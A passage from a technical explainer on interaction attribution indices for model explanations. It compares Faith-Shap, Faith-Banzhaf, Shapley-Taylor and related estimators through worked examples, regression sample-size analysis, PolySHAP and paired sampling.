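The additional requirement is that the scores be a best fit under some weighting of the masks. Any such fit satisfies linearity. Symmetry holds only if the weights depend only on the number of parts kept, and efficiency holds only if the empty and full masks have infinite weight. Tsai and colleagues prove that only the Shapley weights satisfy all three axioms and the dummy axiom. A best fit can violate the dummy axiom when certain parts tend to appear in the same masks, because a regression that lacks some higher-order terms can then attribute the effect of those parts to an irrelevant part that appears with them. Masks that keep each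 part independently prevent this.

Replacing efficiency with a version of 2-efficiency gives Faith-Banzhaf, which weights all 2ⁿ masks equally. Faith-Banzhaf of order k is therefore the order-k surrogate with the highest R² on masks drawn at a keep rate of one half. It need not be exact on any mask, including the full input.

Both indices have closed formulas in terms of Möbius coefficients. For a set S with at most k members,

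FaithShap(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(k−|S|) · |S|/(k+|S|) · C(k, |S|) · Σ a(T) · C(|T|−1, k) / C(|T|+k−1, k+|S|)

FaithBanzhaf(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(k−|S|) · Σ a(T) · C(|T|−|S|−1, k−|S|) / 2^(|T|−|S|)

where both sums run over the sets T that contain S and have more than k members. Each score is a Möbius coefficient plus a correction for the terms that are too large to include. The sign in front of the correction alternates with the size of S. A positive AND term above order k therefore raises the scores of sets of size k, lowers those of size k − 1, and so on downward.

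*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a paper on computing Faith-Shap faster, calls Faith-Shap the principled choice when fidelity to the model matters, because Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index don't minimize this weighted error. That is correct, but it matters only when v has terms above order k. If v has none, the sums in both formulas are empty, so Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor both give the Möbius coefficients and are equally exact.

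### The indices as averages over keep rates

The top-order scores of all five indices are averages of a single curve, D(p), which is the average discrete derivative of S when every other part is present with probability p. D(p) also appeared in the formula for Fourier coefficients at other keep rates. Tsai and colleagues collect the results for Shapley interaction, Banzhaf interaction, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. The result for Faith-Banzhaf follows because its top-order scores equal the Banzhaf interaction scores.

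| Index | Score of a set of size k | Score of a smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | plain average of D(p) over p from 0 to 1 | the same |
| Banzhaf interaction | D(1/2) | the same |
| Shapley-Taylor | average with weight k(1−p)^(k−1) | D(0) |
| Faith-Shap | average with weight proportional to (p(1−p))^(k−1) | Möbius coefficient plus correction |
| Faith-Banzhaf | D(1/2) | Möbius coefficient plus correction |

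When k is 2, Shapley-Taylor gives the most weight to contexts in which nearly everything else is missing, and Faith-Shap to contexts in which about half is present. If a pair interacts in the same way in every context, D(p) is constant and all five indices give that pair the same score, but their scores differ for pairs whose interaction depends on what else is present.

### An AND of three parts

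In an AND of three parts, such as a question that the model answers correctly only when three passages are all present, two of the parts interact only if the third is present. D(p) for a pair is therefore p. Its plain average, its value at p = 1/2 and its Faith-Shap average are all 1/2, while its Shapley-Taylor average is 1/3. The table shows the complete second-order scores and the predictions their sums give. For the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, the constant is v(none), which is 0. R² weights all eight masks equally.

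| | Constant | Single | Pair | None kept | One kept | Two kept | All kept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0.86 |
| Shapley interaction | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 5/2 | −6.62 |
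| Banzhaf interaction | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 9/4 | −4.43 |

The squared deviations of the outputs from their mean add up to 7/8. Shapley-Taylor is off by 1/3 on each of the three masks that keep two parts, for a total squared error of 1/3. Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 on six masks, for a total squared error of 1/6. Faith-Banzhaf is off by 1/8 on every mask, for a total squared error of 1/8. The Shapley interaction scores add up to 2.5 on the full input, where the output is 1.

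Faith-Banzhaf necessarily does best in this comparison, since it minimizes exactly the error that the last column measures. Other tests can rank the indices differently. Removing one part from the full input actually lowers the output by 1, while Faith-Shap predicts a drop of 5/6, Faith-Banzhaf 3/4 and Shapley-Taylor 2/3. Removing two parts also lowers the output by 1, which Faith-Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor predict exactly, while Faith-Shap predicts 7/6. Someone who needs the predicted output on the intact prompt to match the real one has a reason to prefer Faith-Shap or Shapley-Taylor, whatever their R² on half-masked prompts.

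The single scores are negative, even though no part of an AND ever lowers the output, because they offset the pair scores. On the full input, the three pair scores of 1/2 add up to 1.5, and the three single scores of −1/6 bring the Faith-Shap total back to 1. As with "never" and "fails", the single scores change with the maximum order. Faith-Shap gives each part 1/3 at k = 1, −1/6 at k = 2, and 0 at k = 3, where the triple has its own term.

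### Turning the older scores into predictions

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction scores fail as predictors because the sum uses them as weights of AND terms, but the Banzhaf scores work well with different terms. If F(S) is the Fourier coefficient of the set S at a keep rate of one half, the Banzhaf score is 2^|S| F(S). Multiplying this score by the product of (mᵢ − 1/2) over S, instead of the product of the mᵢ, gives the parity term. With these terms, the scores up to order k, plus the mean output as the constant, form the best surrogate of that order, which is Faith-Banzhaf in another notation. For the three-part AND on the full input, the second-order sum is 1/8 + 3 × 1/8 + 3 × 1/8 = 7/8, as in the table.

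The lower-order Shapley interaction scores need to be adjusted. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) introduced n-Shapley values to do this, where n is the maximum order. They keep the Shapley interaction scores at the top order and correct the scores of smaller sets with the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence of fractions that starts 1, −1/2, 1/6. When n is 2, a part's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. This removes the double counting, and the scores add up to the right total for every n.

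Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all recover a function exactly if it has no interactions above the chosen order. For the three-part AND at order two, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap both give 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 for each part and 1/2 for each pair. For the four-part AND, the pair score is 1/3 for n-Shapley values but 3/10 for Faith-Shap. When the second-order indices are used to predict the four-part AND over all sixteen masks, Faith-Banzhaf has an R² of 0.67, Faith-Shap 0.38, n-Shapley values 0.29 and Shapley-Taylor −0.24, which is worse than predicting the mean. Shapley-Taylor predicts 1/2 when exactly three parts are present, although the true output is 0.

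### The case against Shapley-Taylor

Tsai and colleagues object to Shapley-Taylor because it treats interaction orders unequally. With k = 2, the score of a single word in a hundred-word prompt depends on only two masks, one that keeps just that word and one that keeps nothing. The other masks affect only the pair scores, which must also compensate for errors in the single-word scores.

They illustrate this with a group of 11 people working on a task. One person alone produces nothing. Two or more produce 1 unit each, minus a fixed loss for every pair, because some pairs don't cooperate. A sensible description would give each person an effect near 1 and each pair a small negative effect. With a loss of 0.1 per pair, Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because a person alone produces 0. It then divides the whole group's output of 11 − 5.5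 = 5.5 units among the 55 pairs, so each pair gets +0.1. These positive scores imply that people reinforce one another, although every additional pair lowers the output.

If the loss is 0.2 per pair, the full group produces 11 − 11 = 0, and all the Shapley-Taylor scores are zero. The index therefore predicts zero for every group, although a group of five produces 3 units. Faith-Shap gives each person a score of 0.95 and each pair −0.191. When Tsai and colleagues plotted predictions against group size for these functions, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf were close to the true payoff for all sizes except groups of one. Shapley-Taylor was exact for groups of zero, one and eleven, but wrong for sizes two to ten.

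The error can also go the other way. In the paper's other example, 11 family members can each manage a wind turbine that brings in 3 units. Building x turbines costs x + 2 log(x + 1), so each new one costs less than the last, but a single member pays nothing because the family already owns one turbine. Shapley-Taylor gives each member a score of 3, based only on that free case. The 11 scores add up to 33, but the full group earns only about 17. The pair scores must account for the difference, so each is −0.29, which looks like redundancy even though the business has growing returns. Faith-Shap gives 1.20 per member and +0.07 per pair.

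Tsai and colleagues chose both functions so that a part behaves differently alone than with other parts, which is the worst case for Shapley-Taylor. But language models may well behave this way too when their prompts are masked. A prompt with every word but one replaced by a placeholder is an unusual input, and the model's response to it may not be good evidence of what the word does in a normal sentence.

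### The case for Shapley-Taylor

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted scores with a clear meaning, and they did not set out to predict outputs for new masks. Below the top order, a Shapley-Taylor score contains interactions of its own size and nothing else. They test this on a function with a known structure,

v = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + c · m₁m₂m₃

in which each part adds 1 and all three together add a further c. One would expect single scores of 1, they argue, with c divided equally among the three pairs. Shapley-Taylor gives 1 and c/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2, and it inflates larger interactions more. For a pure AND of n parts, its pair scores add up to n/2 instead of 1. If the single scores are then reduced to restore the right total, they come to 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is greater than 6. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3, but their own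 definition gives 1 − c/6.)

The argument predates Faith-Shap but applies to it as well. Faith-Shap gives exactly these scores, 1 − c/6 for each part and c/2 for each pair, and the Faith-Banzhaf scores for single parts turn negative even sooner, when c exceeds 4. A reader who takes a negative score to mean that a part lowers the output will be wrong about all three parts, a mistake that Shapley-Taylor scores don't cause here.

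*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* reports plausible but qualitative findings on three models, and none of them involves predicting the output on a new mask. For a network that scores movie reviews, the index was large for the negation in a sentence about whodunit fans who "won't be disappointed", equal to 0.778 of the total change in output. For a model that answers questions about a text, it showed an interaction between "percentage" in the question and "percent" in the passage. For a random forest that predicts house prices, most of the influential pairs were substitutes, meaning that their interaction had the opposite sign to their single effects, which the paper attributes to correlated features.

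The two aims conflict most clearly in another example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, the majority function. With three parts, the output is 1 when at least two are present. They consider this output to be entirely due to interaction, because no part produces any output alone. The Shapley-Taylor index is consistent with this, giving 0 to each part and 1/3 to each pair. The Shapley interaction index gives 0 to every pair, which they present as a failure of the index, and −2 to the triple. For majority functions with more parts, the sum of its scores over all sets grows without limit and keeps switching sign, while the output to be explained stays at 1.

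For prediction, however, zero is the right score for each pair in the majority function. Two parts reinforce each other when the third is absent, with a derivative of +1, and overlap when it is present, with a derivative of −1. D(p) is therefore 1 − 2p, which averages to zero under the symmetric weights of Faith-Shap and equals zero at p = 1/2. Second-order Faith-Shap gives each part 1/3 and each pair 0, with an R² of 0.67 over the eight masks. Faith-Banzhaf also gives each pair 0, but it gives each part 1/2, with a constant of −1/4, and its R² is 0.75. Shapley-Taylor puts most weight on contexts where the third part is missing, so its pair scores are positive, which indicates synergy, but its R² is only 0.33. At a keep rate of one half, the majority function has no second-order energy, so the best second-order surrogate is linear.

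## How are interaction terms fitted, and how many masks do they cost?

Researchers usually fit interaction terms by least-squares regression, with one column of data for each term. Without a penalty, the regression needs more masks than terms, and the number of terms grows steeply with the order of the interactions. With 100 parts and 10,000 masks, a full set of pair terms improves predictions only if it explains more than about half of what the linear surrogate misses. A penalty on the coefficients lowers this threshold if only a few interactions matter.

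### One column per term

Each mask gives one row of the regression, and each column stands for a set T of parts. The entry is 1 if the mask keeps every part in T and 0 otherwise. With three parts, the mask 110 gives a 1 for the constant, then 1, 1, 0 for the single parts and 1, 0, 0 for the pairs 12, 13 and 23. A linear surrogate uses only the first four of these seven columns. The second-order surrogate is still a weighted sum of columns, so standard regression software can fit both.

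To estimate Faith-Shap, Tsai and colleagues draw masks with probability proportional to their Shapley weights, then run an ordinary regression that must fit the empty and full masks exactly. To correct for drawing masks from a different distribution, one can multiply each squared error by the mask's Shapley weight and divide by the mask's probability of being drawn.

The table counts the columns for 100 parts.

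| Order | New terms | All terms so far, with the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 166,751 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 4,087,976 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 79,375,496 |

A regression with fewer masks than terms has no unique solution, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. A regression on all pairs of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 would therefore need at least 1.25 billion trained networks. Training them would take more than 85 years at the rate of 40,000 a day that Ilyas and colleagues reached.

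### What a block of new terms has to explain

A new block of terms lowers the error of the best possible surrogate, but its coefficients have to come from a limited number of masks, and mistakes in them add error of their own. Let M be the number of masks, q the number of terms, and R the variance that the best surrogate with those q terms leaves unexplained. If the terms are uncorrelated and have variance 1, as parity terms do at a keep rate of one half, each fitted coefficient has an average squared error of about R/(M − q). These errors add up over the q terms, so the average squared error on new masks is about

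R + qR/(M − q) = R · M/(M − q)

Suppose that t more terms reduce the unexplained variance from R to R′. They lower the error on new masks only if R′/(M − q − t) is smaller than R/(M − q), which means that

(R − R′)/R > t/(M − q)

The left side is the share of the old residual that the new terms explain. The right side is the share of the spare masks that the new terms use up. The number of spare masks is the total number of masks minus the number of terms already in the fit.

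With 100 parts and 10,000 masks, the linear surrogate has 101 terms, which is 9,899 fewer than the number of masks. Including all pairs adds 4,950 terms, about half that difference, so the pairs have to explain at least 50 per cent of the linear surrogate's residual. Otherwise, the second-order surrogate predicts new masks worse than the linear one, even though the best possible second-order surrogate would predict them better.

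| Masks (100 parts) | Share of the linear residual that all pairs must explain | Factor by which fitting multiplies the second-order residual |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 84% | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 50,000 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 1.05 |

On the movie reviews from Kang and colleagues, the linear surrogate left about 32 per cent of the variance unexplained and the second-order one about 10 per cent, so the pairs explained roughly two thirds of the linear residual. If a 100-word prompt had the same split, the second-order fit would reach an R² of about 0.80 with 10,000 masks, against 0.68 for the linear fit. With 6,000 masks, the R² would be 0.37 for the second-order fit and 0.67 for the linear fit. The two fits would have the same R² at about 7,300 masks.

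An unpenalised fit of this kind would have worked poorly in the attention-head experiment of Butler and colleagues, which had 96 heads and 5,000 masks. To improve on the linear fit, the 4,560 pairs would have had to explain 93 per cent of its residual.

These figures are approximate because the error formula assumes that the columns are normally distributed and the residual is independent noise. Columns built from masks take only two values, and most of the residual usually comes from omitted higher-order terms, which are a fixed function of the mask. These terms are uncorrelated with the fitted ones but not independent of them. The formula is least reliable when M is only slightly larger than q, because a few unlucky masks can then make the fit very unstable. The 50 per cent figure is a rough guide, and close cases should be decided by a test on held-out masks.

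### An L1 penalty

Least squares pays for every column, including those whose true coefficient is zero. An L1 penalty, also known as the lasso, avoids much of this cost by minimizing

(1/M) Σ (v(S) − g(S))² + λ Σ |b_T|

where the second sum runs over the terms and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ilyas and colleagues used this penalty on single scores, and it shrinks the coefficients of interaction terms and drops the small ones in the same way.

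A simple case shows how much it can save. Suppose that the columns are uncorrelated and only s of the q terms have non-zero coefficients. Sampling error makes each irrelevant coefficient look slightly different from zero, typically by √(R/M). Among q such errors, the largest is about √(2 ln q) times the typical one, so a threshold at that level removes nearly all irrelevant terms. Each relevant term is shrunk by the same amount. The added error on new masks is then about

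s(2 ln q + 1) · R/M

With 10,000 masks and 5,051 terms, 50 of them relevant, the lasso's added error is 9 per cent of R, compared with 102 per cent for unpenalised least squares. Including all triples increases the number of terms 33-fold but raises the lasso's added error only to 13 per cent, because that error depends on the logarithm of q, the number of terms. Unpenalised least squares has no unique solution with the triples included. The 13 per cent figure is optimistic, since 166,751 columns can't all be uncorrelated over 10,000 masks. In that case, the theory of the lasso requires small groups of columns to be nearly uncorrelated.

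The reduction in masks depends on the interactions being few and large. If the whole linear residual were instead spread evenly over the 4,950 pairs, each pair's energy would be about eight times too small to pass the threshold, so the penalised fit would drop them all and return a linear surrogate. Unpenalised least squares would do far better, because the pairs would together explain much more than half of the residual.

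The number of interaction terms also depends on the notation, since a single AND of three parts expands into eight parity terms, counting the constant. The notation does not change the predictions of an unpenalised fit, but under a penalty the same function can count as simple in one notation and more complex in the other.

Tsai and colleagues tested the penalised regression on second-order Faith-Shap scores. They used 50 movie-review excerpts of 15 words each, scored by the language model BERT, and a table of bank-marketing data with 17 features. They counted how many model evaluations each index needed before the mean squared error between its pair scores and their exact values fell to 0.001.

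| Index and method | Movie reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap, regression with L1 penalty | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor, sampled orderings | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction, sampled orderings | 3,960 | 10,422 |

The regression needed between a third and a twelfth as many evaluations as the other methods. Part of the advantage comes from using each output for every score, whereas an ordering contributes to only some scores. This comparison doesn't show how much the penalty helps, because it includes no unpenalised regression. Second-order surrogates have only 121 terms for 15 words and 154 for 17 features, so even an unpenalised fit would have had more than five masks per term. The indices also have different exact values, and a fixed distance of 0.001 may be easier to reach for some than for others.

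On the same kind of reviews, with 4,000 masks each, the penalised fit found interactions that make sense to a reader. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the strongest interaction was between "Never" and "forgot". The pair scored +0.818, although each word had a negative score individually.

The penalty reduces the number of masks needed, but the table still has a column for every term. With 10,000 masks and all terms up to order five, it would have about 800 billion entries. Methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid building it.

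### Averages instead of a regression

Each score can also be estimated separately, as an average over masks. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) does this for interaction indices of any order. It runs the model on a sampled mask and then updates a running average for every set up to the chosen order. The output's weight in each average depends only on the size of the mask and on how many members of the set the mask keeps. There are few masks of the smallest and largest sizes, so the algorithm runs all of those instead of sampling them. It also tracks the variance of each average to estimate the sampling error of each score.

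This approach has no minimum number of masks and no large system of equations to solve. But each mask updates every term up to the chosen order. With 100 parts, that is 5,050 updates per mask at order two and about 79 million at order five.

The averages are also noisier than regression coefficients. All of the variation in the output acts as noise in an average, whereas in a regression the other terms account for most of it and only the unexplained remainder adds noise to a given coefficient. At a keep rate of one half, the average of the output times a parity term has a squared error of about Var(v)/M, compared with R/(M − q) for the regression. With 10,000 masks and the movie-review split from above, the regression's squared error is five times smaller. A second-order surrogate built from the averages would have an R² of only about 0.4, compared with 0.68 for the linear regression, because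 its 5,051 coefficients each have a squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance, and these add up to about half of it.

Regression can also estimate the Shapley interaction index, but one regression isn't enough because the index's scores are not the coefficients of a single best fit. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) solves one weighted regression for each order in turn, and its estimates converge to the index. The paper also tests a single regression for all orders, which does not converge to the correct values.

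### PolySHAP

People often want only one score per part, usually the Shapley value. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear surrogate. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds interaction terms to that regression to estimate the single scores more accurately.

The user can choose any collection of sets with two or more parts, which the paper calls the interaction frontier. The regression uses the Shapley weights and has one AND column for each part and each chosen set. If the collection contains all sets up to order k, the coefficients are the Faith-Shap scores. The collection can also be partial, such as all pairs and some triples. Fumagalli and colleagues add low orders first because small sets are fully present in more masks. At a keep rate of one half, a pair is fully present in 1/4 of the masks and a set of five in 1/32.

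After the fit, PolySHAP divides each interaction score equally among its members:

Shapley value of part i = bᵢ + Σ b_T/|T|, over all chosen sets T that contain i

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this formula gives the exact Shapley values when the regression uses all 2ⁿ masks, no matter which interaction terms it contains. The proof uses a general property of least squares. Fitting a linear surrogate directly to v gives the same result as fitting a larger surrogate to v and then fitting the linear one to its predictions, provided that the larger one contains all the linear columns. Interaction terms therefore don't change the quantity that PolySHAP estimates and can only reduce the error from sampling masks.

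How large the sample has to be depends on the number of terms. A theorem by Musco and Witter from 2025 covers masks drawn in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how strongly each mask's output can pull the fit. With q terms, about

q log(q/δ) + q/(εδ)

masks are enough, up to a constant factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted surrogate's Shapley-weighted squared error is then at most 1 + ε times that of the best surrogate with the same terms. The number of masks grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, as in the approximate formula above, and not with 2ⁿ. But the theorem compares the fit only with the best surrogate of its own kind, which may itself be poor. And because of the unspecified constant, it can't say whether 10,000 masks are enough for 5,051 terms.

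For a linear surrogate, the leverage score of a mask is one divided by the number of masks of the same size, so sampling masks by leverage score makes every size equally likely. Fumagalli and colleagues know of no simple formula for higher orders. They found that the higher-order scores differed little in practice and recommend using the linear ones throughout.

Solving the regression takes on the order of Mq² + q³ steps, and the conversion to Shapley values takes nq. For 100 parts and 10,000 masks, going from a linear to a second-order fit raises the number of steps from about 10⁸ to 4 × 10¹¹, which is still manageable on an ordinary computer. With all triples, a single q × q matrix would need more than 200 gigabytes. In most applications, the model runs take more computing time than the regression. For a vision transformer with 16 image patches, Fumagalli and colleagues found that the differences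 in computing time between the surrogates were negligible compared with the time taken by the model calls.

They tested PolySHAP on 15 combinations of model and dataset, with 30 inputs each, and compared the estimates with exact Shapley values. The models were random forests for tabular data and neural networks for images and text. The next table gives results for independently drawn masks. Each entry is the mean squared error of the estimated Shapley values divided by that of the linear fit on the same number of masks, so values below 1 are improvements.

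| Data | Parts | Masks | Half of the pairs | All pairs | Half of the triples added | All triples added | All sets of four added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 12 | 1,140 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Images (ResNet18) | 14 | 1,590 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4,749 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.50 | |
| Synthetic, correlated groups | 60 | 2,900 | 0.25 | 0.41 | | | |
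| Health survey (NHANES) | 79 | 3,174 | 0.42 | 20 | | | |
| Communities and crime | 101 | 6,188 | 0.34 | 1.0 | | | |

Pairs helped a great deal when there were many more masks than terms, but the error rose again whenever the number of terms came close to the number of masks. On the health survey, the full second-order fit has 3,160 terms for 3,174 masks, and its error was 20 times that of the linear fit. Including only half of the pairs more than halved the error on the same data. The error also rose for the image classifier at order four (1,470 terms for 1,590 masks) and for the breast cancer data at order three (4,525 terms for 4,749 masks).

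These errors are in Shapley values rather than predictions for new masks, so they don't directly test the 50 per cent rule, but they do confirm the mechanism behind it. In the three largest cases, using half of the pairs gave better estimates than using all of them.

### Masks in complementary pairs

Paired sampling, a much older technique, improves KernelSHAP without adding any columns. For each sampled mask, it also runs the complement, which keeps only the parts the first mask removed. This was known to work well in practice, and PolySHAP explains why. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, on paired masks, the linear and second-order fits give exactly the same Shapley values.

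The reason is a cancellation. Take any second-order surrogate and subtract its prediction for the complement from its prediction for the mask. The constant disappears, and a single part contributes bᵢ(2mᵢ − 1), since its entry is mᵢ in one mask and 1 − mᵢ in the other. For a pair, the difference is

mᵢmⱼ − (1 − mᵢ)(1 − mⱼ) = mᵢ + mⱼ − 1

The product has vanished. The right side equals ½(2mᵢ − 1) + ½(2mⱼ − 1), so the pair has the same effect on the difference as adding half of its score to each of its two members. The whole difference is

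Σ (bᵢ + ½ Σ bᵢⱼ)(2mᵢ − 1)

where the inner sum runs over all j other than i. The bracket is the Shapley value of part i from the conversion formula. A linear surrogate with those values as its scores gives exactly the same differences, so nothing in the differences can tell the two surrogates apart.

The other half of the data consists of the sums of the two outputs. In every sum, a single part contributes mᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) = 1, so the sums add no information about the Shapley values. Both masks of a pair also have the same Shapley weight, so the regression splits into one fit to the differences, which determines the Shapley values, and another to the sums, which the linear surrogate can't improve.

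The four versions of "Her acting never fails to impress" from the first section form two such pairs. With both words present the output is 4 and with neither it is 1, a difference of 3. With only "never" it is 0 and with only "fails" it is −1, a difference of 1. So the two scores must add up to 3 and differ by 1, which gives +2 for "never" and +1 for "fails". The second-order surrogate has scores of −1 and −2 for the words and 6 for the pair. Adding half of the 6 to each word's score also gives +2 and +1.

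Mayer and Wüthrich had proved a special case in *Shapley Values* (2025). They showed that paired sampling recovers the exact Shapley values if the value function has no interactions above order two. The new theorem also covers functions with higher-order interactions. For those functions, the estimates are no longer exact, but adding pair terms still doesn't change them.

In the experiments, pairing reduced the linear fit's error by a factor of 21 on the bike rentals, about 5 on the health survey and 6 on the crime data, with the same number of model runs. On the health survey, the paired linear fit was about 90 times more accurate than the unpaired second-order fit.

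Pairing has a price, however, since M masks provide only M/2 differences. Let Bₖ again be the energy of order k. At a keep rate of one half and with many more masks than terms, the approximation from above gives these squared errors for a single coefficient:

| Fit | Approximate squared error |
|---|---|
| Linear, independent masks | (B₂ + B₃ + B₄ + …)/M |
| Linear, paired masks | 2(B₃ + B₅ + …)/M |
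| Second-order, independent masks | (B₃ + B₄ + B₅ + …)/M |

Pairing removes the even orders from the error and doubles the contribution of the odd ones. It therefore helps a linear fit only if even-order interactions have more energy than odd-order ones, as they do when most of the interaction energy is in pairs. If masks are plentiful and B₃ dominates the higher orders, a fit with explicit pair terms on independent masks can be about twice as accurate as the paired linear fit. Results for DistilBERT, a small language model that classified 14-word review excerpts, are consistent with this. The errors were 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the linear fit without pairing, 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ with pairing, and 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the second-order fit on independent masks.

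Once the masks are paired, triples are the first interaction terms that can change the Shapley values. Sets of four, like pairs, add nothing. Fumagalli and colleagues found this in experiments and conjectured that every even order is redundant. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) shows why this holds in general. Paired sampling isolates the portion of the function that changes sign when every part is switched, and parity terms of even order don't change sign. In that paper's tests with 10,000 masks, paired sampling with only odd-order terms beat independent sampling on all datasets. Including even orders made the paired estimates slightly worse, because these terms used up some of a fixed number of columns.

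Adding triples helps some models far more than others. For the five random forests with up to 15 features, adding all triples to the paired fit reduced the error by factors of about 50 to more than 10,000. For the four of the paper's five neural networks whose errors it tabulates, which have up to 16 parts, the reduction was between 18 and 64 per cent. With 60 or more parts, the budget allowed only a few triples, and the improvements were modest.

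If only Shapley values are needed, pair terms therefore help by reducing sampling error with independent masks, and they are unnecessary with paired masks. They can still help predict the output for new masks. In the example with "never" and "fails", paired masks give good single scores, but the linear surrogate misses the pair's energy and has an R² of 0.36.

Paired masks even make the pair scores harder to fit, because only the sums contain information about them beyond what the linear fit already uses. With 100 parts, 10,000 paired masks give only 5,000 sums for fitting the constant and 4,950 pair scores. By the earlier formula, fitting would multiply the residual in the sums by about 100, compared with 2 for independent masks. A second-order surrogate meant for prediction should therefore use independent masks unless there are many more masks than terms.

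### Exact scores from every mask

When the number of parts, n, is small enough, one can run the model on all 2ⁿ masks and compute Faith-Shap exactly. This eliminates sampling error, but turning the outputs into scores can itself be slow. Kim and Lee's TT-FSI algorithm speeds up this step.

In the closed formula for Faith-Shap, the correction for a set S sums over all sets T that contain S and are larger than the chosen order, and a direct implementation visits every such pair of S and T. Kim and Lee use the fact that the weight of T in this sum depends only on the sizes of S and T. Their algorithm goes through the parts one at a time and counts how many so far belong to S and how many to T. Pairs with the same counts can share the rest of the computation. The technique comes from tensor-train decomposition, which represents a very large array as a chain of small ones.

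For 14 parts and order three, TT-FSI took 25 milliseconds and 21 megabytes of memory. The exact mode of shapiq, a software library for Shapley interactions, took 2 seconds and 4.1 gigabytes because it builds a matrix with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns for n parts. A direct implementation of the formula took 6.9 seconds. With 20 parts, TT-FSI took 8 seconds, shapiq ran out of memory, and the direct implementation took more than an hour.

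The comparison overstates what the tensor method contributes. According to Kim and Lee's own analysis, its speed advantage over the direct formula grows with the number of parts only at order four and above, and is at most a constant factor at orders two and three. In their appendix, a plain dynamic program written with fast array operations took 8.4 milliseconds for 14 parts and 37.7 for 16 on an ordinary processor, compared with 25 and 156 for TT-FSI. Much of the reported speedup therefore comes from the slowness of the two baselines. On a graphics card in single precision, however, TT-FSI was 4 to 19 times faster than the same dynamic program.

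Kim and Lee also report that sampling methods had sizeable errors with a budget of 10,000 masks, but these figures are hard to interpret. With 10 parts there are only 1,024 possible masks, so the budget could have covered each one several times. Yet two different sampling methods had the same error of 0.39 at order four with 10 parts. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, and the methods may have been estimating a different index.

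TT-FSI needs the model's output for every mask, so it doesn't reduce the number of model runs. Kim and Lee estimate that this limits it to about 25 parts. The roughly one million predictions for their 20-feature credit data took only 2.5 seconds because the models were small. Butler and colleagues needed 1.7 seconds per mask for attention heads. At that rate, running every mask of 20 heads would take about three weeks, and each additional head would double the time.

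## Why are redundancy and XOR-like dependence hard for low-order terms?

When many parts can replace one another, the output depends on terms of every order, and the terms for single parts and pairs make up a smaller share of the total as the number of parts grows. An XOR of several parts depends on one term that contains all of them. At a keep rate of one half, a surrogate without that term can't predict the XOR at all.

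### Interchangeable parts

Suppose that a prompt contains four passages and each one states the answer to a question. The output is 1 if the model answers correctly, which it does whenever at least one passage is left. For k interchangeable parts of this kind,

v = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − mₖ)

because the product is 1 only when all k parts are missing. Multiplying it out gives the Möbius expansion. Every non-empty subset of the k parts has an AND term, with a weight of +1 if the subset has an odd number of members and −1 if it has an even number.

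The signs alternate because each order corrects the overcounting of the order below it. With all four passages present, the single scores add up to 4, the six pairs subtract 6, the four triples add 4 and the last term subtracts 1, which leaves the correct output of 1. Cutting the expansion after the pairs leaves a prediction of

k − k(k − 1)/2

for the full set. This is −2 for four parts and −5 for five. Adding the triples brings the four-part prediction to 2, which is still wrong. For ten parts, the prediction is −35 after the pairs, 85 after the triples and −125 after the sets of four, and the error starts to shrink only at order six. An expansion cut at order j is exact only for masks that keep at most j of the interchangeable parts.

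### Refitting the low-order terms

A regression doesn't have to use the Möbius coefficients. It can choose whatever low-order scores predict best, and at a keep rate of one half the Fourier coefficients determine how well it can do. For k interchangeable parts, each of the 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty subsets has a coefficient of the same size, 1/2ᵏ, so each accounts for the same share of the variance. The best possible R² is therefore the fraction of subsets that the surrogate includes:

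linear R² = k / (2ᵏ − 1)

second-order R² = (k + k(k − 1)/2) / (2ᵏ − 1)

An AND of k parts has coefficients of the same size, so these limits apply to it too. The predictions in the table are for interchangeable parts, where the true output is 1 when all parts are kept and 0 when none are.

| k | Linear R² | Second-order R² | Expansion cut after pairs, all kept | Refitted second-order, all kept | Refitted second-order, none kept |
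|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
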